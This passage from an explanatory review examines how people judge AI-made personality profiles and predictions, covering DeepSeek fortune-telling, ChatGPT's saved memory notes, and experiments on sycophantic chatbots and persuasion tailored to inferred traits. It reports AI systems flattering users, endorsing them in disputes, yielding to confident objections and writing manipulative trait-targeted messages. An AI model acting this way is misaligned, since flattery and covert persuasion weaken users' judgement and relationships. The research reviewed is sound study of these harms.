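People who believed the astrology prediction also tended to believe the AI one. Lee and colleagues estimated that, with the other things they measured held equal, people rated the AI prediction 0.31 points higher for each extra point they gave the astrology prediction, and 0.46 points higher for each extra point they gave the personality prediction. These are regression slopes, so they aren't comparable with the correlations elsewhere in this subject. The researchers call this pattern "rational superstition", in which people trust a scientific-looking system for unscientific reasons.

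The experiment was bound to find some correlation of this kind. Each person read nearly the same description three times, so anyone who thought it fitted would rate all three highly, whatever they thought of horoscopes. The favourable group also had three favourable predictions to rate, while the unfavourable group had none, and the researchers don't list this difference among the things they adjusted for. That difference alone would produce a correlation of only about .1, so the repeated wording probably matters more.

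A separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs provides better evidence, because it was unrelated to investing. People who scored 20 points higher on it, about one standard deviation, rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. But every item was a claim to agree with, such as that black cats can bring bad luck, so people who tend to agree with statements would score high on both measures.

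The researchers had expected careful thinkers to find AI more credible than astrology. They measured thinking style with a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort and with trick questions, such as what place you are in after you overtake the runner in second place (second). The combined score did not significantly predict how valid people found the AI prediction, nor did it significantly change the gap between AI and astrology.

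For each extra point on the thinking score, which ran from about −4 to 3, perceived validity rose by an estimated 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26). This null result fits either no relationship or a modest one in which analytic people found the AI prediction slightly *more* valid. It fits poorly with the idea that analytic people see through such predictions. The thesis did find that favourability had slightly less influence on analytic people's ratings of the predictions' reliability, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and only just reached significance.

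Interest in the topic predicted perceived validity more clearly, with each extra point of interest in one's future investing, on a scale from 1 to 5, associated with a 0.27-point rise. People who ask a chatbot to describe them are presumably interested in the answer. Self-rated gullibility was not clearly related to perceived validity in the main analysis, but participants completed the gullibility questionnaire after rating the predictions and may not have wanted to admit they had been fooled.

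The experiment differs from Ruth's case because its predictions concerned investment behaviour and weren't written from posts. Like Forer's sketch, they also lacked the personal details of a real profile. No participant read a prediction that an AI had really made from their own behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred a real prediction to a fictitious one.

### Two sets of scores, equally convincing

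In the experiment by Matšenas and colleagues, participants rated two real assessments, one from a chatbot and one from a questionnaire, at about 4 out of 5 each. The two sets of scores correlated at only .38 to .58, though we would expect them to be nearly the same if people could recognise accurate scores.

By the median formula, the two methods would put about 30% of people on opposite sides of the average at a correlation of .58, and about 38% at .38. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a person's two scores would differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 79th. Someone could score as average in agreeableness by one method and as more agreeable than nearly four in five people by the other.

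Matšenas and colleagues also found that the chatbot and the questionnaire gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion, yet people did not rate either method's scores on those traits as significantly less accurate. When asked which method was better overall, people on average rated the two equally accurate, but individual answers ranged from a strong preference for the chatbot to a strong preference for the questionnaire.

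Part of the reason may be that participants were rating numbers. Few people know what a score of 62 out of 100 for agreeableness means, so they have little basis for saying it should have been 45. Although the average ratings were similar, ratings of the chatbot's scores varied more from person to person, especially for conscientiousness and extraversion, possibly because some people noticed that the chatbot had misjudged them.

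The experiment had 33 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference in perceived accuracy. Everyone also talked to the chatbot before filling in the questionnaire, and this order may have affected the ratings. In the blind comparison by Yun and colleagues, most people did prefer the questionnaire. Those participants chose between two charts of their values shown side by side, which may be a more sensitive test than separate ratings out of five.

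### Fortune-telling with chatbots

A fortune can visibly fail in a way that a personality profile can't, for example when a promised job offer never arrives. AI fortune-telling, which became a trend in China in 2025, is therefore useful for studying how people deal with a machine's mistakes.

*Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23,340 comments about fortune-telling with the chatbot DeepSeek, collected from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, and on interviews with 26 users and 6 professional fortune-tellers. A DeepSeek model sorted the comments by attitude, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human coders on a sample of 224. About 43% of the comments expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Among the comments that took a side, about 71% expressed belief.

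Selective posting could produce a figure like that even if the readings were usually wrong. Suppose, using numbers invented to match, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a prediction and 200 of the predictions come true by luck. If one in four of the lucky people posts about it, and only one in 40 of the others does, there will be 50 posts about hits and 20 about misses. Then 71% of the posts report success, although only 20% of the predictions came true. Li and colleagues point out that people with no interest in fortune-telling are unlikely to comment. Some of the disbelief is also suspect, because professional fortune-tellers advertised in the comments by criticizing DeepSeek.

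Individual users select in a similar way. One was impressed that DeepSeek knew about a change of school in fourth grade, but didn't say how many other claims the reading made. One interviewee's boyfriend kept asking DeepSeek to interpret tarot cards to find out whether he had been caught breaking traffic rules. The interviewee found the answers "incredibly accurate". One answer was that the police might have seen him but couldn't be bothered to ticket him, which fits any case where no ticket arrives, whether or not police were there.

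When a reading clearly failed, users often blamed the prompt or complained that DeepSeek had drawn up the birth chart wrongly. Both explanations leave the fortune-telling method unquestioned. Other users counted failures against the chatbot. One noted on 8 April that the job offer it had predicted would come by the 7th had not arrived.

Many users also checked the readings themselves, by asking DeepSeek the same question in separate chats or comparing its answer with those of other chatbots such as Gemini and Doubao. They were sensibly suspicious of contradictory answers. But some treated agreement between chatbots as evidence that the reading was correct, although the chatbots may have learned the same astrological rules from the same websites. One user pasted Gemini's objections into DeepSeek, which then endorsed Gemini's view. The user concluded that Gemini knew slightly more, but a sycophantic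 model might have agreed with any confident objection.

For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (2026), Ling, Zheng and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had used AI for fortune-telling and examined 1,842 online posts and interactions. Several interviewees repeated a question, sometimes with small changes, until they liked the answer. A 52-year-old business owner described making the chatbot "tell again and again until I'm happy with it".

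Asking again nearly guarantees success. If each reading has a chance *q* of satisfying the user, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* readings will do so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

| Number of readings | Chance of a satisfying one if *q* is 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

If someone keeps getting readings until one feels right, their rating of that one reflects their patience and what they hoped to hear. Ruth would have the same problem if she regenerated her profile until it sounded like her. To learn anything from repetition, she would have to decide in advance how many profiles to request, keep them all, and look at what they have in common.

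Many of Ling's interviewees wanted comfort or entertainment, so people who asked again were not always trying to find out the truth. The interviewees were more cautious when a major decision was at stake. One user told Li's team that the readings eased the stress of preparing for an exam, but said, "I don't believe it's real." Such a user may rate a reading highly because it was soothing.

Some users also noticed how general and positive the readings were. Ling and colleagues quote complaints that the answers seemed "templated" and that follow-up answers could contradict earlier ones. A 32-year-old who used the tools every week found the results too "normal" because they always offered messages such as "stay hopeful". This user thought such messages were good in themselves but felt little on reading them. Encouragement can therefore lose its effect when repeated. By contrast, another interviewee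 trusted AI more than a human fortune-teller because a human might try to please the client. That is a poor reason to prefer a chatbot, because the way companies train chatbots can also make them flatter users.

### Explanations as a remedy

If people trust a machine's judgement too readily, an obvious remedy is to show them how the machine reached it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested this with a working E-meter, which estimated the mood of a text from 600 words whose associations with mood it had learned from 6,249 diary-like entries. Its accuracy was mediocre. The estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in how writers of such entries rated their own moods, and were off by about 16 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100.

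The researchers asked 41 people to write at least 100 words each about an emotional experience. About half saw only the gauge. The others also saw which words moved it, with positive words highlighted in green and negative words in orange or red. Because the program did little more than add up the scores of individual words, the highlighting revealed nearly everything about how it worked.

Afterwards, people rated how positive their writing was, how positive the meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the meter was. The difference between the first two ratings is the meter's error in the writer's own opinion. Among people who saw only the gauge, a larger error was strongly correlated with lower perceived accuracy (−.90). Among those who saw the highlighting, the correlation was −.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of 18.

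The table gives the accuracy ratings that the researchers' regression predicts, out of 7.

| Gap between the writer's view and the meter's | Gauge only | Gauge and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The explanation, which highlighted parts of the writer's text, lowered trust among people who thought the meter was right and raised it among people who thought it was wrong. Those who agreed with the meter saw mistakes they would otherwise have missed. One person who had written "I was not thrilled" saw the meter count "thrilled" as a very positive word. Those who disagreed with the meter could at least see that it was responding to their text. Without the highlighting, some people guessed that it was measuring how fast they typed.

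Whether the explanation improved people's ratings depends on what they should be judging. As ratings of the program overall, they arguably got better, because the meter was mediocre for everybody and the explanation moved both extremes towards the middle. But they became a worse guide to whether a particular reading was right, since people who saw the highlighting responded less to the reading's accuracy and found a badly wrong one more acceptable.

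An explanation can also raise trust without being informative. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which animations that gave only an impression of transparency made users overconfident in a system, even when it made mistakes.

If profiles work like the meter, the effect of asking for evidence would depend on whether Ruth already agreed with the sentence. She accepts that she would rather be alone in the workshop than at a party, but she might trust that sentence less if she learned that the chatbot inferred it from one time she left early. If it told her that she was anxious and she disagreed, a list of posts about checking labels might persuade her, even though those posts could equally show that she is careful.

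A chatbot's explanation is also harder to verify than the E-meter's. The words the E-meter highlighted did move its gauge, but a chatbot writes its reasons the same way it writes the profile, and they may not have influenced the sentence they are supposed to justify. Even if the posts it cites exist and support the claim, Ruth can't tell from its answer whether the chatbot would have written the same sentence without them.

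## Flattery by assistants that hold a profile of the user

So far, Ruth has asked for a profile, read it and decided what to make of it. But many assistants keep information about their users between conversations. If Ruth's does, it may write a description of her without being asked and use it when she wants advice about something else.

The assistant's software stores a profile as text notes about the user and adds some of them to what the model reads before it answers. The model itself doesn't change. If a note mentions that Ruth repairs bicycles, the model can recommend a tool without asking about her hobbies. If another describes her as conscientious, the model will probably treat that as a fact, even if the only evidence was a post about medicine labels.

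### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference, 2026) examined the notes ChatGPT had saved about real users. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and Europe, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 notes about 65 of them, or about 32 each.

Only 84 of these notes, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. The researchers identified requests by searching the messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". The 96% counted as unrequested is approximate, because this search can miss requests worded differently and can mistake a question about saving money for a request. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got a similar result from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.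 Using a search that also covered other languages and misspellings, they found that over 95% of the notes were unrequested.

Dash and colleagues report that 52% of the notes contained psychological information. The researchers had GPT-4o look for seven kinds of mental state in each note, the broadest being "desires", which included preferences and goals. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological notes and emotions in only 14%, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT had analysed the personality of half its users. One note said that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was, and it counted as psychological because it described the user's knowledge. Others were more intimate, such as a note that someone feared failure, especially in career decisions.

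The paper also reports that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users had said, but that figure comes from a measure of how many of a note's words appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier notes. A note made of common words could score well even if the user had never said anything like it. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47%.

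A better measure came from asking GPT-4o whether each note followed from the user's history. It judged that 77% of the notes repeated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% were reasonable inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. At 32 notes per person, the 9% with weak or no support would be about three notes each. Some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

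A note can also accurately record what a user said and still be wrong about the user. If Ruth tells ChatGPT that she always finishes what she starts, it can record her claim correctly, but the claim may be untrue. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory also tended to turn temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Similarly, if Ruth complained of one anxious week, ChatGPT might record that she is an anxious person.

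### How the memory has changed

Both teams studied notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations, under a system that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages of ChatGPT's memory. In April 2024 the company introduced saved memories, which it says relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, though the two studies suggest that most of the cues were not instructions. In April 2025 it added a background process, called dreaming, that drew on past chats, so the notes that Dash and colleagues counted may not have been everything ChatGPT could use. In June 2026 OpenAI began to introduce a more capable version of dreaming that combines information from many conversations and revises it over time.

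The 96% figure therefore describes an older system. In the new one, a background process creates most of the notes, so it matters less whether the user asked for a particular note and more whether the user can see and correct it. Users can now read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, correct it and say which topics it should bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* adds that a separate feature shows which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. How much these controls help depends on whether people use them. In the earlier study of profiles based on word counts, participants were reluctant to edit even statements they disagreed with.

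### What a profile does to the answers

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tests whether information about a user makes models more sycophantic. Kelley and Riedl invented 500 users by choosing ages, jobs, Big Five traits and other details at random, and had GPT-4o turn each set into a short description. Nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, then answered the same questions with and without a description, and were not told how to use it.

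The questions came from requests for personal advice, disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, and debates in which the user agreed or disagreed with a position the model had just defended. GPT-4o mini compared the two answers to each question. The table shows how often it chose the personalised answer as having more of each quality, averaged over the nine models. If the description made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

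| Quality | Advice | Disputes | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 66% | 64% | – |
| Hedging or deference | 70% | 68% | – |
| Acceptance of how the user framed the problem | 27% | 51% | – |
| Openness to the user's position | – | – | 70% |

Personalised answers were usually more soothing and more tentative. In disputes, they were no more likely to accept the user's account, and they assigned responsibility in the same way. When users asked for advice, personalised answers challenged their account more often. Kelley and Riedl conclude that a profile makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and more accommodating when it acts as a peer.

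That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the results, because the researchers scored advice for whether it accepted the user's framing, but scored debates for openness to the user's position. The difference between the two roles could therefore come from the measures. The independence may also be less admirable than it sounds. Kelley and Riedl say that the models challenged users by reinterpreting their problems in terms of their traits. But the researchers had assigned those traits at random, so there was no reason to think the traits had caused the problems. If Ruth asked how to find time for her bicycle frames, a model with a note about her perfectionism might tell her that time wasn't the real issue, which would count as challenging her framing even if she really was short of time.

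The percentages also don't show how large the differences were. GPT-4o mini could choose the personalised answer every time even if that answer contained only one extra sympathetic phrase.

In a check with one model, Qwen3 235B, adding neutral text instead of a description had no effect on openness. Adding only demographic details had nearly as much effect as a full profile. The models were also more open to users whose descriptions suggested they would like validation. On factual questions, a profile did not systematically increase sycophancy.

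Kelley and Riedl then had two copies of Qwen3 argue for ten rounds, one defending a position and the other playing a user who objected. Giving the defender a description of the user did not significantly change how often it abandoned its position. But when the simulated user also argued from invented personal experience, the odds that the defender would give way were about 2.4 times as high as with generic objections. They were about 4.6 times as high in a similar test, where the defender had to keep advising the user to pursue a long-term goal over an immediate preference. Some of those personal arguments may have been good reasons to change position, since a user's experience can be relevant to what the user should do.

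No real people took part in these tests, so they can't show how anyone would react to the answers.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested personalisation in *Tailored to you* by having 992 participants talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot started each day with no information about the participant. In a second group, it received a summary of their earlier conversations, and in a third, it received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

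The researchers report differences as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by a standard deviation. A *d* of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large. (For measures taken daily, they used only the variation left after accounting for stable differences between people, which makes *d* look larger.)

People rated the chatbot with memory (*d* = 0.67) and the one with the questionnaire (*d* = 0.79) as much more tailored to them than the ordinary one. But they felt no closer to the personalised chatbots, didn't find them significantly more competent, useful, friendly or creepy, and reported no greater regret about what they had told them. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose over the five days at about the same rate in every group. The team attributes this to repeated use, but the study had no group that never chatted, so they can't rule out that people's ratings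 drift upwards when they answer the same questions every day.

The few differences between groups did not all favour personalisation. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice (*d* = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the result for the memory group, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The team notes that the instructions telling both chatbots to personalise their answers may be responsible.

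Participants also did a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. Personalisation did not make them accept more of the impossible suggestions, but people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (*d* = 0.17). The number of personal details people revealed also rose slightly faster in the memory group. Both differences came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for multiple comparisons, so they may be due to chance.

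The experiment could have missed small effects, since the researchers had designed it to detect a *d* of 0.3. It also did not test flattery. The chatbots used what people had said about themselves and had no instructions to infer further traits, and the researchers did not vary how sycophantic they were. But the results count against the idea that being remembered is enough to make people feel close to a chatbot or trust it uncritically.

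### Cold reading

Cold reading is a technique that some fortune-tellers and stage psychics use to seem to know a stranger. The reader makes a claim that could fit many people, watches the reaction and adjusts. The client often supplies the details and later remembers them as things the reader knew.

A chatbot can produce something similar if the user corrects its profile. The table imagines how this might happen to Ruth.

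| | Cold reader and client | Chatbot and Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The reader mentions unfinished business. | The chatbot writes that Ruth finishes what she starts. |
| Reaction | The client looks doubtful, then mentions a sister she hasn't called. | Ruth objects that two frames have been in pieces since spring. |
| Adjustment | The reader says that the sister was the unfinished business. | The chatbot agrees and says that she delays because her standards are so high. |
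| Later use | The reader brings up the sister again, as if from insight. | The chatbot stores a note that she is a perfectionist, and months later uses it to explain why she hasn't applied for a job. |

The comparison with cold reading is only an analogy, because a cold reader may set out to deceive, while a chatbot can produce the same pattern without intending to. The chatbot also can't see Ruth's face, but it can keep a record of what she said for much longer than a cold reader would remember it. Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots revise profiles in this way.

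The chatbot in the table is right to accept the correction, because the frames are good evidence and a profiler that ignored them would be worse. Its mistake comes next, when it treats evidence against one compliment as support for another. A proper revision would say that Ruth leaves some of her own projects unfinished and that her posts don't show why.

Its agreement also tells Ruth little about whether her correction was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of users' corrections are true, and that a chatbot accepts 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. The chance that a correction is true, given that the chatbot accepted it, is

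(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.71.

Before the chatbot agreed, the chance that Ruth's correction was right was 70%. If the chatbot accepted only 20% of false corrections, its agreement would raise that chance to about 92%. Ruth could test whether it readily accepts false corrections by opening a new conversation and making one that she knows is false.

She should also base any accuracy rating on the first version of the profile. After three rounds of corrections, it will fit her better because she has written part of it.

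### Disputes with other people

The best evidence on how sycophantic answers affect people comes from conversations about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

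The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing AI compared with the critical one. The ratings ran from 1 to 7, except for trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
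| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

So people preferred the AI that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They also called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as others used such words to describe the critical AI.

The figures combine the effects of endorsement and criticism, because the comparison was with an AI that took the other side. A comparison with a neutral AI would probably have shown smaller differences. Nobody established who was at fault in the real disputes, so some of the people who felt they were in the right may have been. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, and did not check who later apologised or came back to the AI.

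Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version of the study in *Science* with a third experiment, in which 801 people read replies labelled as coming from a person or from an AI. The label made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how much they wanted to repair the relationship. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This could matter for an assistant with a profile if users think it is objective because it knows about them, but the experiment did not involve profiles.

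### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a fairer comparison and a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The three groups with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, on topics that included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where agreement could do some harm. For the neutral version, a second call to the model removed affirming language from its answers.

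By the end, people who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 (*d* = 0.20). They did not spend less time with others. They still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale.

People also felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, although it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. In Akbulut's experiment, too, people grew closer to a chatbot without memory. An assistant evidently doesn't need a profile to make people feel that it knows them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that memory could strengthen these effects but did not test this.

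In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions and chose which to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The same preference could lead Ruth to keep the assistant whose profile of her she likes best.

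### Does flattery change how people see themselves?

The three-week experiment found little sign that a flattering assistant inflates its users' opinion of themselves. People with the sycophantic AI did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person than the neutral group did (*d* = 0.06). They rated themselves slightly higher against the particular people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but this difference could also be due to chance. Intellectual humility was almost identical in the two groups.

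These results don't rule out a small change. Judging by its reported *p*-value, the first estimate is compatible with a true *d* from about −0.05 to 0.17. At the upper end, someone in the middle of the neutral group would move up to about the 57th percentile. Three weeks is also short compared with the years someone may use an assistant. In the Google DeepMind experiment, five days with a personalised chatbot made no difference to people's confidence in their general ability to cope, but it tested personalisation without deliberate flattery.

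Measuring a person's general self-regard may also miss the effect of a profile. Cheng's participants changed their view of their own conduct in one dispute, and Ibrahim's sycophantic AI affirmed people's views and reasoning about particular situations. A profile instead assigns a trait, and the older experiments with astrological profiles and skin-sensor labels suggest that this can change how people describe themselves. If a chatbot repeatedly calls Ruth a perfectionist, she might start to describe herself as one without thinking any better of herself overall.

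The fear is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested whether a flattering profile from a chatbot has this effect, or whether the effect lasts. A direct test would randomly give people flattering or plain profiles, have an assistant refer to those profiles for several months, and compare questionnaire answers from before and after. Ratings by friends would help show whether people had changed or only described themselves differently. The test would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1, whereas Ibrahim's groups had roughly 340 each.

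### The case for warmth

An assistant can be warm toward users without flattering them. People who ask for help with a personal problem often want understanding as well as information. A kind description may also be true, and someone who tends to underrate their own work could learn from an accurate compliment.

There is also evidence that a warm tone doesn't distort people's judgement. In one of Cheng's experiments, the replies came in either a neutral, machine-like style or the style of a close friend. The style had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, but the position the reply took had a large effect. An assistant could therefore sympathise with Ruth about a quarrel and still tell her that she owes a colleague an apology.

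Warmth and agreement may be harder to separate in practice. Kelley and Riedl note that users may take sympathy and hedging for agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which training models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Cheng's team rewrote finished replies in a friendlier style, which leaves their positions unchanged, but training a model to be warm may change the positions it takes.

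### Developers' rules

Anthropic tells its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, not to be sycophantic, flatter users or optimise for engagement. OpenAI stated in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that an assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them. These rules show what the companies intend, but Vennemeyer's team found that both companies' models still sometimes praise users too much.

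According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI also instructed ChatGPT to save information that would be useful in later conversations and to leave out trivial, short-lived, sensitive or overly personal details unless the user asked. The rules didn't cover compliments. A note that Ruth is a perfectionist would arguably have complied, since the trait is lasting, seems useful to know and isn't especially sensitive. If she finds the note in her memory summary, she could replace it with a concrete fact, such as that two of her bicycle frames have been in pieces since spring.

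## Persuasion and manipulation with inferred profiles

Someone who wants to sell Ruth insurance or win her vote could use a stored note that she is a perfectionist to choose or word a message. An insurer, for example, could send her an advert about costly mistakes. Showing her the profile could also win her trust. If a chatbot describes her in a way that feels right, she might tell it more about herself and follow its advice.

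Using a profile to choose a message works only if the profile is accurate enough. But a few Barnum statements might win the trust of the person it describes, because for that the profile only has to feel accurate.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Open persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation exploits a person's weakness or gets around their judgement, usually in a way they would object to if they noticed.

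Suppose a campaign group reads Ruth's posts and writes to tell her that the council plans to cut her bus route. The group tailored the message to her, but she knows who sent it and can check the claim. Now suppose an insurer uses a model to pick out anxious people, including Ruth, and sends them the line "One slip can end a career." The line may be true, but the insurer chose Ruth because she frightens easily, whether or not she needs the policy, and she doesn't know why she received it. Secrecy makes manipulation easier, but people can also manipulate each other openly, for example by making someone feel guilty.

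### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence that inferred traits can sell things. The researchers ran three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by Likes. Using a database of people who had shared their Likes and answered a 100-item questionnaire, they found Likes that went with high or low scores on a trait. They then inferred each person's trait from a single Like. People who liked "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

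The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women, with some adverts designed for extraverts and others for introverts. The second promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness. The table shows how many of every 100,000 people reached bought something or installed the app.

| Audience | Matching advert | Mismatched advert |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted (beauty retailer) | 16 | 8 |
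| Extraverted (beauty retailer) | 14 | 11 |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a matching beauty advert were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. That was about five extra purchases per 100,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks. For the crossword app, the whole advantage of matching came from the low-openness audience. The high-openness audience responded slightly better to the mismatched advert, though this could be due to chance.

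The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. An advert about winding down after a hard day led 0.37% of them to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual advert about "intense action". No extraverted audience saw either advert, so the calmer one may have worked better regardless of personality, although Matz and colleagues report further evidence against this.

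The main criticism of these experiments is that advertising platforms don't assign people to adverts at random. The advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform chooses who in it sees each advert, favouring people it expects to respond. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different mixes of people. A difference in sales could then come from the people rather than the adverts. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy* reports signs of this uneven delivery in a more recent campaign on Meta's platforms.

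In the first two campaigns, comparing matched with mismatched adverts largely cancels out any advantage that one advert had in both audiences, such as the introverted advert reaching keener shoppers. But it can't cancel differences that depend on the pairing, such as the platform finding the keenest puzzle fans for one advert in only one audience. In the low-openness audience, which produced the crossword result, the matching advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, but the people reached could have differed in many other ways. The matched campaigns sold more overall, but it is less certain that the match was the reason.

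### Messages that models write for a trait

Advertisers used to need a copywriter for every version of a message, and language models have removed most of that cost. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3 prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They then had 471 people compare adverts written for the two ends of a trait. People who scored higher on openness, conscientiousness or extraversion tended to prefer the advert for the high end of that trait, with standardised effects of .16 to .29. They found no such effect for agreeableness.

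In a later experiment, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advert. They still rated the advert as more effective when it matched their extraversion, but the match had no significant effect on how much they would pay for the phone. How persuasive people find an advert can therefore differ from its actual effect, much as how accurate they find a profile can differ from its actual accuracy. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also used ratings in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, and found that people judged real political adverts more persuasive if the adverts suited their level of openness.

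In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), tailoring messages to people's Big Five scores had no detectable effect on how they rated individual messages. Ninety people recalled five moments from the past week, and GPT-4o wrote messages that might have encouraged them to exercise at those moments. It used four methods, each with and without the person's scores.

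Hofer and colleagues did find that people who received a larger share of trait-tailored messages rated the messages as more personalised and appropriate overall. They suggest that tailoring may work through repeated exposure. However, they did not randomly assign these shares, which varied because each version of the model controlled when it sent messages. People whose circumstances led the model to send more tailored messages may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their ratings.

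All of these experiments measured people's traits with questionnaires. A persuader who inferred traits from posts would make more mistakes, so the results are closer to an upper limit on how much a profile like Ruth's would help with persuasion.

### Debates and political conversations

Unlike a fixed advert, a chatbot can adapt its argument during a conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

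GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent without it, with 81% higher odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent. The best evidence for personalisation would be a significant advantage over GPT-4 without the information, which the paper reported only because of a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers put the increase in odds at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, and wrote that they can't conclusively establish an added benefit from personalisation. The information may still have helped, since the experiment was too small to settle the question.

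*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample of 76,977 British adults, who each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model given the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added.

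| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

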